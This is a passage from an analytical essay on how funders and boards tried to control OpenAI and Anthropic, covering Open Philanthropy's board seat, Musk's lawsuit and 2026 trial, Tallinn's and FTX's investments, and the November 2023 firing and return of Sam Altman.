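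This mattered in 2023, when Altman wanted to remove Toner from the board. If Open Philanthropy had still held a right to appoint a director, it could have insisted on keeping her or named a replacement. She was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman that November, and she lost her seat in the settlement that brought him back. None of the directors OpenAI added in March 2024 had an obvious link to Open Philanthropy.

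Lawyers could have drafted a longer-lasting right to a board seat in 2017, but it is less clear that OpenAI would have accepted it. By late 2021, OpenAI would also have had a good reason to resist, because the right would have belonged to an organization whose co-founder was married to the president of a rival laboratory. Any competent board would have worried about whoever he sent.

### The link with Anthropic

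Open Philanthropy also had a staff member, Luke Muehlhauser, on Anthropic's early board. He stepped down in May 2024 to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. He explained that the role conflicted with Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy. Moskovitz had been an early investor in Anthropic, but the announcement mentioned no right for Open Philanthropy to fill Muehlhauser's seat. Nobody from Open Philanthropy was among the directors Anthropic listed in 2026.

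A funder that pays for policy work will sometimes back rules that an AI company opposes, which is awkward for an employee of the funder who also has a duty to the company as a director. Some observers found Muehlhauser's reason for leaving odd, since they thought a safety-minded company ought to tolerate a director whose employer wants stronger regulation. Karnofsky's conflict came from his family, while Muehlhauser's came from his job. Both men's connections in a small field helped make them natural choices for the board and later gave them reasons to leave.

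Karnofsky also left Open Philanthropy but stayed on its board. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* he explained that he no longer did much grantmaking and wanted to end confusion about his role, especially since he was married to the president of a major AI company. In 2025 he joined that company, Anthropic, as he told 80,000 Hours in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. His wife's shares gave him a large financial stake in it, and the interviewers noted that nobody could regard him as independent wherever he worked.

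His case for working there differs from the case for the 2017 grant. He argues that a leading AI company can develop cheap safety measures that competitors may copy, try out rules that governments could later require, and find out what the newest models can do. An employee can help with all of this without legal power over the company. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, also moved to Anthropic, to help design the character of its Claude models, as he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Both men may have some influence there, but they hold it personally, as employees of the company.

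Christiano, a third person from the 2017 disclosures, joined the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. The Foundation made him only a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). There is no sign that Open Philanthropy's grant played a part in his appointment, which his career explains well enough.

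### Endorsement as the price

A month after the grant, the blogger Ben Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that people were wrong to call the seat cheap. He reasoned that if $30 million was trivial to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else from the deal, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support, which signaled to others that OpenAI was a sound place to work on AI safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

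Several readers objected. One pointed out that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it hardly needed a charity's endorsement. Perhaps OpenAI wanted Karnofsky's advice and charged for the seat only as an excuse to refuse other groups. Another reader suggested that the $1 billion in pledges might arrive slowly, which would make $30 million quite valuable after all. Someone also doubted that the grant would convince anyone that OpenAI was serious about safety.

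Hoffman answered that he was thinking about newcomers a year later, who would see Open Philanthropy funding OpenAI as part of its safety program, hear no loud criticism from the other groups it funded, and assume there was a consensus. If the money did matter to OpenAI, he thought the grant was even worse, because it would be expanding an organization whose mission increased the risk.

Open Philanthropy's own conduct gives Hoffman some support. In 2016 it limited its first grant to MIRI to $500,000, partly because a large grant might signal a stronger endorsement than it intended. A few months later it gave OpenAI 60 times as much. By October 2017 it worried less about the signal from a bigger MIRI grant, because it had made several more grants in the field. That is reasonable, but its grant to OpenAI was still much larger.

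The most serious version of the worry is about people, since researchers were worth more to OpenAI than $30 million. One defender of the grant estimated that staff motivated by concern about AI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. He did not think the grant was why most of them went to OpenAI, and he thought their presence there was probably good overall. Someone who accepts his estimate but values their safety work less could easily conclude that their presence was bad overall. Karnofsky would dispute the estimate. He told 80,000 Hours that if everyone who shared his concerns stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because plenty of others want to win.

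Hoffman was right that Open Philanthropy's endorsement was part of what it gave OpenAI in exchange for the board seat, but he didn't show that it was most of it. OpenAI may have wanted the money and advice as well as the endorsement. To measure the endorsement's value, one would need to know how many people joined OpenAI because of it, and nobody seems to have asked them.

### Whether the money made a difference

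Defenders of the grant respond to the charge that it sped up AI by arguing that OpenAI didn't need the money. The defender who had gone back to the old messages said Altman welcomed Open Philanthropy to join but would not have minded if it declined. Startups often give board seats to large early backers, so the offer was not a sign of desperation. This defender thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and set up its for-profit arm sooner, or the original donors would have given more. He even hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed things down a little.

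A critic replied by comparing OpenAI's early research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw would cost $1 million and have a 1% chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract big investors. Thirty draws would give an organization with no other money a 26% chance of success. If it could already afford 100 draws, another 30 would raise its chance from about 63% to 73%. If it could already afford 1,000, another 30 would make almost no difference.

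The defender thought this a bad analogy because investors often back a laboratory for its story and for modest progress along the way. He may be right about investors, but the example shows why it matters whether OpenAI could actually draw on $1 billion. OpenAI's spending in 2017 and the size of Musk's donations suggest that it was much closer to the middle case than to the last one. The grant therefore probably helped OpenAI somewhat, though a laboratory with those founders seems unlikely to have gone without funding for long.

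Even a small acceleration could outweigh the benefits. One supporter said the grant would be an amazingly good deal if it made the whole race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. A critic thought the true acceleration was far larger, and was unsure how much a greater focus on alignment would achieve inside a company that was also racing to build more powerful systems. They disagreed mainly about the size of these effects, which nobody has measured.

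Karnofsky defended the grant himself in January 2023, in Patel's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster progress is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also judged the grant separately from whether OpenAI was good for the world, because much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He seems to have ranked it among Open Philanthropy's better grants, though that sentence is garbled in the transcript.

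He described the seat as one for "a few years", at a crucial early time. On this view, losing it was not a failure, because the plan was to shape OpenAI while it was young. The 2017 reasoning fits this view less well. Open Philanthropy had justified the size of the grant partly by how important OpenAI might be if transformative AI came within 20 years, and had wanted to be able to respond to situations it could not foresee. Early influence can have lasting effects, but it is a poor substitute for having a vote when those situations arise.

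### What would count as success

In 2017, Open Philanthropy said it would review the grant informally every year and more thoroughly after three years. It would then consider whether OpenAI looked like a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI become one. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has apparently never published the three-year review.

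The first test is too easy to pass, because OpenAI could be a positive force even if the grant contributed nothing. The second test is the right one, and good evidence for it would be a specific decision, such as a delayed release or a better rule for the board, that the people present credited to Karnofsky. A director's everyday influence is hard to isolate, even for the other directors, but after nine years one might expect the people involved to be able to share at least one example.

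The examples supporters offer are weak. OpenAI had a strong alignment group during Karnofsky's term, but Christiano was already there when Open Philanthropy made the grant. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years, and one commenter thought this alone justified the $30 million. But the promise came nearly two years after Karnofsky left and covered 20% of what OpenAI had at the time. If OpenAI's computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, the figure another commenter used, that amount would be less than 0.1% of its capacity by 2027. Within a year of the promise, OpenAI disbanded the team that was meant to receive the computing power.

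The clearest effect of the grant is probably Toner's vote to dismiss Altman in November 2023. The board had six members, so a majority needed four, and exactly four voted to dismiss him. If Toner owed her seat to Karnofsky's invitation and Karnofsky owed his to the grant, then the $30 million helped put in place a vote that the dismissal needed to pass. A director with ties to the funder was willing to act, but that was not enough to keep Altman out for more than a few days.

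One defender argues that this should not count against the original decision. When the board dismissed Altman, people betting on the outcome thought he might well stay away, and if he had, many of the grant's critics would now call it a triumph. That is a fair point about luck, but Open Philanthropy could have foreseen some of the weaknesses in 2017. The seat was one vote on a board that could grow, it came with no announced right of succession, and it depended on a man with unusually close ties to the people he was supervising.

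The financial cost was modest. The 2017 grant to MIRI was meant to cover about half its budget, which implies spending of about $2.5 million a year. The $30 million given to OpenAI could have funded an organization of that size for about 12 years. Someone who thought OpenAI might become one of the most important organizations in the world could reasonably prefer a chance to influence it. The larger downsides, if they were real, were faster AI progress and people taking the grant as a reason to work at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's published case for the grant had not weighed either of them.

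## Backers without a lasting vote: Musk, Tallinn and FTX

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came with a vote for a few years. Three other backers of AI organizations ended up with less. Elon Musk resigned from OpenAI's board before it created a for-profit arm, the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn chose not to take a seat on Anthropic's board, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought Anthropic shares that apparently carried no votes.

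### Musk's money and the fight over control

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 after concluding that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI. The most detailed public record of Musk's gifts is FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the text of a January 2026 ruling in his later lawsuit. He gave $5 million a quarter from 2016 into 2017 and paid $12.7 million in office rent up to September 2020, for a total of about $38 million. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) said it received roughly $133.2 million in donations from 2016 to 2020, so Musk gave more than a quarter.

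Musk gave OpenAI money in quarterly instalments, so he could withhold later payments. These gifts came to $20 million a year, more than half of what OpenAI seems to have spent in 2017.

That year the founders decided that AGI would need far more capital than donors would supply. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever leaned towards a for-profit affiliate. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, and using Tesla as the "cash cow" to fund it. They also disagreed about who would be in charge. Altman later testified that Musk had first demanded 90% of the for-profit company and then a smaller share, but always a majority (Taha, 2026, *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI*). Brockman wrote privately that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose".

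With a majority stake, Musk could not have been outvoted, but OpenAI's safety would have depended on his judgment. Altman told the court that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they didn't want any one person to control AGI. Someone worried about AI risk could reasonably have refused Musk a majority stake for that reason, even if Altman also had more selfish reasons.

On 20 September 2017 Musk told the others either to do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk. In November Brockman and Sutskever showed Musk ideas for raising more donations.

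In his private journal, however, Brockman wrote after talking to Sutskever on 6 November that they really wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose. He did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also thought converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

These entries are bad for OpenAI because they show that Brockman doubted the assurances Musk was getting, but they are weaker evidence of a settled plan. Brockman wrote that it wasn't clear how they would get to a b-corp, and OpenAI announced its for-profit arm sixteen months later, not three. In January 2018 he was still telling Musk that OpenAI would "try" its best to remain a nonprofit, which fell short of a commitment. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that a reader could take the entries as a sign of intent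 to deceive, and left the question for trial.

Musk resigned from the board in February 2018. OpenAI announced that his departure would remove a potential conflict with Tesla's work on AI and that he would continue to donate and advise. He had already stopped the quarterly gifts, and from then on he paid only the rent, just under $10 million over nearly three years. He therefore gave up his vote and most of his financial leverage at about the same time. Staying might not have helped him much, because the board apparently had five members before he left, and three of them favoured a for-profit affiliate.

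Altman still sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither, though he asked OpenAI to make clear that he had no financial interest in the new company. The ruling on FindLaw found no evidence that Altman told him OpenAI had set the cap on investors' profits above $250 billion, or that it moved substantially all of the nonprofit's intellectual property, along with its staff, into the for-profit arm. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had wondered in 2018 whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans.

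### The charitable trust claim

Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case, and sued again in federal court in August. By then he owned a competitor, xAI. He wanted about $150 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit structure undone.

Musk had no signed agreement giving him a say. Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claim that OpenAI had broken an express contract, and in October 2025 he dropped a claim based on an implied contract. His main remaining argument was that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and intends to bind the recipient to it. A gift for a charity's general purposes doesn't create one. Musk said he had given on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source.

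OpenAI replied that Musk had attached no conditions and that its tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted gifts. It also argued that he had never donated to OpenAI directly. He had given through another charity, YC.org, and through donor-advised funds, which let a donor take a tax deduction immediately and recommend later where the money should go. The funds own the money once they receive it, and OpenAI argued that he therefore had no interest left to defend in court.

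The judge disagreed about standing, the right to sue. She held that a donor who creates a charitable trust can sue to enforce it, even if the money passed through an intermediary. Whether Musk had attached his two conditions was a disputed question for the trial.

A donor in one of the cases she relied on did this better. A foundation endowed a professorship at the University of California, Los Angeles, to support research in heart and chest surgery. Under its written terms, the money would go to another medical school if the university failed to meet the conditions. When the foundation said that the university had not hired a qualified person, a California court let it sue. Musk, by contrast, had to reconstruct his terms from emails and testimony. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor quoted by Fortune (2025), said that without a binding contract a donor cannot stop a nonprofit from converting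 to a for-profit company.

### The 2026 trial

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

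Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI's leaders had made Musk a binding promise or broken one. The jurors answered only questions about the time limits on the verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Under the three-year limit, a claim filed in August 2024 was too late if Musk knew or should have known of the problem before August 2021. He said he learned how far OpenAI had changed only in 2023, when it announced a $10 billion deal with Microsoft. But the jury's finding that he sued too late is unsurprising, because he had also testified that he began to suspect a swindle in 2017, and in September 2020 he wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

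The time limit for suing is a serious problem for any backer who plans to go to court if things go wrong. When an organization changes gradually, as OpenAI did, a donor who sues at the first worrying step may have little to show a judge. If he waits until the change is obvious, the deadline may have passed years earlier. A director, by contrast, can object to each step as it comes up.

Besides objecting to the suit's timing, OpenAI's lawyers said that nobody had promised to keep the organization a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not have control. Musk's Tesla proposal makes it harder to believe that he had always insisted on an independent nonprofit, although he also said in 2017 that OpenAI should remain a "philanthropic endeavor". His interest in slowing a competitor is a good reason to be suspicious of his account, but it doesn't explain what Brockman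 wrote in his journal.

Musk complained that the court had ruled on a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact and had substantial evidence for its answer. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal in late May, along with a possible second phase of the case, on competition law. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

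### Tallinn's attempt to displace other money

Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, became worried about AI in 2009 after a four-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. He then invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups, some of them AI companies. "I want to displace money that doesn't care", he said in an April 2023 Semafor interview, *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*.

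Jaan Tallinn was both an investor in DeepMind and a director. His fund ended up with about 1% of the company, far too little to decide whether to sell it. At OpenAI, he met regularly with Dario Amodei and others and offered to pay for safety research. OpenAI listed him as a new donor in 2018, although Semafor reports that he put no money in.

Tallinn contacted Amodei immediately after hearing that he was leaving to start Anthropic, and later led the company's first big funding round, worth $124 million. He liked the idea of a laboratory focused on safety but worried that another competitor might speed up AI development. Instead of joining the board himself, he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, who he thought would represent his worries well. The investment gave Tallinn access to the founders and some influence over who became a director, but there is no public sign that it gave him a right to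 choose Muehlhauser's successor when Muehlhauser left in 2024.

By 2023 Tallinn thought the strategy had failed. The Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research, but Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded would not sign it. Anthropic said that its policy was not to sign petitions, and that it welcomed the debate. Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the laboratories he had seen, and said it had delayed its chatbot Claude over safety concerns. But he wasn't sure anyone should be building such systems, and he wanted governments to limit the computing power developers could use for training.

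He has since defended the investment on narrower grounds. He accepts that it is fair to ask why someone afraid of AI would invest in it, but he thinks Anthropic's founders could have raised the same amount from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps at a better price. He thinks they took his money because they didn't want the profit motive to play a large part in their early strategy. He also gives his profits to AI safety work, which he expects to need more money if AI advances quickly. It isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined to invest.

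This is a reasonable defence of the investment, but no longer an argument about influence. If venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic anyway, Tallinn's investment did little to speed up AI, but also gave him little bargaining power. It also displaced other investors' money only temporarily, since Google had put $300 million into Anthropic by the time of the interview. Giving away the profits could still do a lot of good, but he admits that shares in a private company are hard to sell, so he may not be able to turn them into grants in time if powerful AI arrives very soon.

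Critics also worry that investing in a company signals approval of it. One person who could have invested in Anthropic declined because he did not want to appear to approve of its plans or become biased in its favour. Another suggested that Tallinn publish his concerns about a company before investing, so that people thinking of working there could weigh them. Tallinn agreed that the signal had made him hesitate. He thought it plausible that friendly investors had helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he wasn't sure.

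### FTX's shares and their new owners

In 2022 FTX bought about 8% of Anthropic for $500 million, four times the size of the round Tallinn had led. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also funded work on AI risk, so he looked like another sympathetic investor. According to Tallinn, the FTX shares carried no votes.

FTX went bankrupt that November. Contributors to an online discussion, *If FTX is liquidated who ends up controlling Anthropic*, could not tell whether FTX's shares in Anthropic carried voting rights or whether Anthropic could restrict who bought them, because Anthropic's governing documents were not public.

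The managers of a bankrupt company's estate have to raise money for its creditors, and they can't reject a high bid on the grounds that the bidder cares less about AI safety. Judge John Dorsey approved a sale in February 2024, and in March the estate agreed to sell about two-thirds of its Anthropic stake for $884 million, according to Unchained. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reports that the largest buyer, an investment company tied to the Abu Dhabi government, took nearly $500 million worth. At the sale price, that was roughly 3% of Anthropic. The trading firm Jane Street, the Ford Foundation and funds managed by Fidelity also bought shares.

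The buyers of FTX's shares may be responsible owners, but nobody chose them for their views on AI risk. If the shares had carried votes, the votes could have gone to those buyers. Withholding votes protected Anthropic from whoever ended up with the shares, but it would also have kept a careful investor from voting against a dangerous plan. A company can instead let a right lapse when the shares change hands, or tie it to a named person. A backer whose right is tied to a person risks losing it when that person leaves, as Open Philanthropy found with Karnofsky's seat.

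### What each backer could enforce

| Backer | Support | Formal say | What the backer could enforce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk | About $38 million in gifts to OpenAI | Director until February 2018 | Conditions on his gifts, if he could prove them and sued in time |
| Tallinn | Led Anthropic's $124 million first round | No board seat at Anthropic | A shareholder's rights, with no known power over safety decisions |
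| FTX | $500 million for about 8% of Anthropic | Apparently no votes | Its financial rights as a shareholder |

Karnofsky's seat was better than any of these while it lasted, because he could question managers and vote before a decision took effect. Musk had the same power for about two years, with more money behind it, but he left before the decision he later challenged in court. He threatened to stop paying in 2017 and sued in 2024, but did very little in the years between, when OpenAI was building its for-profit arm and he could still have sued in time.

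Tallinn was well informed and spoke up in public, but Anthropic could listen to him without changing its plans. FTX's case mainly raises the question of whether an investor's rights will last, since even a generous and sympathetic investor can go bankrupt within a year.

FTX paid the most, $500 million, and apparently got no vote, while Open Philanthropy got a director for $30 million. Timing explains much of the difference, because OpenAI was a young nonprofit in 2017 and Anthropic could attract large investors by 2022. For someone who thinks faster AI development is dangerous, FTX's purchase is the hardest of the three to justify as a way to gain control, since it funded a leading developer's growth and gave FTX no formal say in how Anthropic used the money.

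## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive of the company the nonprofit controlled. The directors had enough votes to do this, unlike Musk, Tallinn and FTX, who had no votes when they might have wanted them. By 21 November the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving.

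### A company under a charity

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no owners. In its certificate of incorporation, they irrevocably dedicated its property to safe AI research and ruled out private gain, according to The FLAW's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*. In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and that its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

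The Charter's most unusual promise was that OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety, and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Somebody at OpenAI would have to judge the project's values as well as its chances, so the promise was incomplete in Hart's sense.

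By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computers and staff. It created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" partnership that could take investment and give employees a financial stake. It limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019). Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they had fallen to less than 10 times the investment, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

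The cap could weaken the pressure for profit in the most important case, where AGI produced enormous wealth, because investors who had already reached their cap would gain nothing more from a risky release. Investors below the cap still had the usual reasons to want growth, and even a tenfold return leaves plenty of room for that.

### What the board could and could not do

The nonprofit was the partnership's general partner, which gave it the power to manage the company. Its board could hire and dismiss the chief executive, and investors could not vote the directors out. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if they lost everything they had put in. OpenAI printed a warning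 to this effect in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork.

These were much stronger control rights than Karnofsky's single seat or anything Musk had in writing. But the partnership employed most of OpenAI's staff, so nearly everyone who could tell the directors what was going on ultimately worked for the chief executive. The directors had some advisers in 2023, but there is no sign that they had their own staff. They also had no money to match that of Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and in 2023 agreed to invest another $10 billion.

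Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in November 2018, told the court in Musk's 2026 lawsuit that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the structure. She thought it could resist pressure from investors, but only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). OpenAI apparently did not require managers to get the board's approval before releasing a model. The directors could therefore object to a release only if they heard about it in time, and their main power, to dismiss the chief executive, was mostly useful after a release.

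### The six directors

The board had nine members in 2021 and six by November 2023. Those who had left included Reid Hoffman, an investor, and Shivon Zilis, who had worked for Musk. Three of the remaining directors, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, worked for the company. The other three, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Helen Toner, were independent. D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora, and Karnofsky had invited Toner to take his place.

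The board was able to dismiss Altman in 2023 partly because several seats happened to be empty after the departures. Sutskever, who had since left OpenAI, testified in October 2025 that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). The four directors who voted to dismiss Altman would have been one short of a majority on a board of nine.

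The majority was also fragile. In October 2023 Toner published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to obviously inappropriate for a director, and at one point he supported removing her. If Altman had gotten an ally appointed in her place, the board would have split three to three.

### What the directors had not heard

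Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised. "I was used to the board not being very informed," she said, according to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) live coverage of the trial in The Verge. OpenAI's managers may well have thought of ChatGPT as a minor release and not expected it to become famous. That would still show a weakness in the arrangement, because if managers tell the board only about what they consider important, the board will hear late about anything they misjudge.

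Another complaint concerned reviews by OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that evaluated risky releases. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed that group's review, according to Particle News' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the release of GPT-4 in India was another warning sign for the directors.

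McCauley said that Altman's behavior had caused "repeated crisis events" and that senior staff had brought their worries to the board. "We had real doubs that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", she said. This was a serious problem because the board had no staff of its own and got most of its information from Altman or from people who worked for him.

### The memo

Toner testified that the dismissal began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman. After some discussion, one or more of the independent directors, probably D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He wrote a second memo about Brockman.

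Sutskever sent the memos only to the three independent directors, and he used disappearing emails for the one on Altman because he feared a leak. He thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". This explains why the directors told so few people before the dismissal.

The memo on Altman relied heavily on Murati, who supplied most or all of the screenshots and several of the stories. Sutskever named other people the directors might want to question, but he did not speak to them and knew of no director who did. When lawyers asked why he hadn't, he said it hadn't occurred to him. One accusation concerned a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's main model. Sutskever admitted he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, and said he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge.

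The directors had reasonable grounds to distrust Altman. Toner and McCauley had dealt with him for years, and Murati later repeated some of her complaints under oath. But the directors could have checked the details with several more witnesses, and stronger evidence might have helped when others asked for proof.

### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job. It said it no longer had confidence in him (OpenAI, 2023). It gave no examples to support its claim about his candour. The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, but expected him to stay at the company. Brockman resigned the same day. Three researchers also left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's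 *AI coup* (2023).

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had no warning of Altman's dismissal. Testifying in 2026, he said a director should have contacted him first because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. He also said he could not get clear reasons from the board afterwards and feared that many employees would leave, Courthouse News reports. Within 24 hours, Microsoft had a backup plan to take in OpenAI's leaders and much of its staff, according to The American Bazaar.

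Over the weekend the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever recalled a call in which Anthropic's founders Dario and Daniela Amodei were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles. He said the talks ended very quickly. He also said Toner had told the board about the proposal, though he didn't know which side had approached the other first, and that the other directors were much more supportive than he was. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner has publicly denied arranging the call and disputes that the other directors supported a merger. At the trial she said she had thought making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", as Lopatto (2026) reports.

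A merger was consistent with OpenAI's 2019 statement that it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, even if its investors got nothing, to avoid a dangerous race. But the choice of Anthropic looked bad for Toner, since she had worked at Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei. OpenAI's lawyers asked Sutskever about these connections. There is no evidence that the connections motivated the dismissal, and Sutskever, who led the effort against Altman, strongly opposed merging.

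Altman and Brockman were in touch with the staff, and McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of the two men phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Murati, whom the board had appointed interim chief executive, tried to bring Altman back. On Sunday 19 November the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch. According to Fortune (2023), Shear wrote publicly that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", and that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

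At 12:17 a.m. California time on Monday 20 November, The Information reported Nadella's announcement that Altman, Brockman and others would join Microsoft. At 6:49 a.m., it reported on a letter in which OpenAI staff threatened to quit. The staff told the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and demanded that they resign and reinstate Altman. SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis* reports that the staff also wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone at OpenAI. Sutskever signed the letter too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

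Nearly all of OpenAI's employees seem to have signed the letter, though the exact total is a little uncertain. Published counts differ mainly because people kept signing all day. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reports that the journalist Kara Swisher counted 505 signatures early on and that there were more than 700 by the afternoon. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives 747 out of 770 employees, or 97%, by the end of the day. The Associated Press saw a copy with a majority of the staff's names but could not confirm that every name belonged to an employee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

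Many employees also had money at stake. Before the dismissal, OpenAI had been arranging for outside investors to buy employees' shares at a price that reportedly valued the company at about $86 billion. The crisis put the sale in doubt. After Altman's return, OpenAI went ahead with it and gave employees an extra month to sign up.

Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman.

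### The settlement and the review

Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. OpenAI announced on 29 November that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. The old directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats, and the new board promised an independent review of what had happened.

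Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings, though OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that the company did not publish the full report. Altman returned to the board at the same time, and three new directors joined it.

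The lawyers found that trust between the old board and Altman had broken down. They concluded that the directors had described their reasons accurately in November, and had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. They had acted quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. The lawyers found that the directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

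The last phrase sounds more favorable to Altman than it is. A board can dismiss a chief executive without proof that it must, and most boards would consider a loss of trust sufficient reason. The lawyers also worked for a committee of two directors who had joined as part of the deal to bring Altman back. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt those directors' independence. The summary says the old board acted within its rights, so it is not an obvious whitewash, but nobody outside OpenAI can check what the lawyers left out of it.

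### How far the accounts agree

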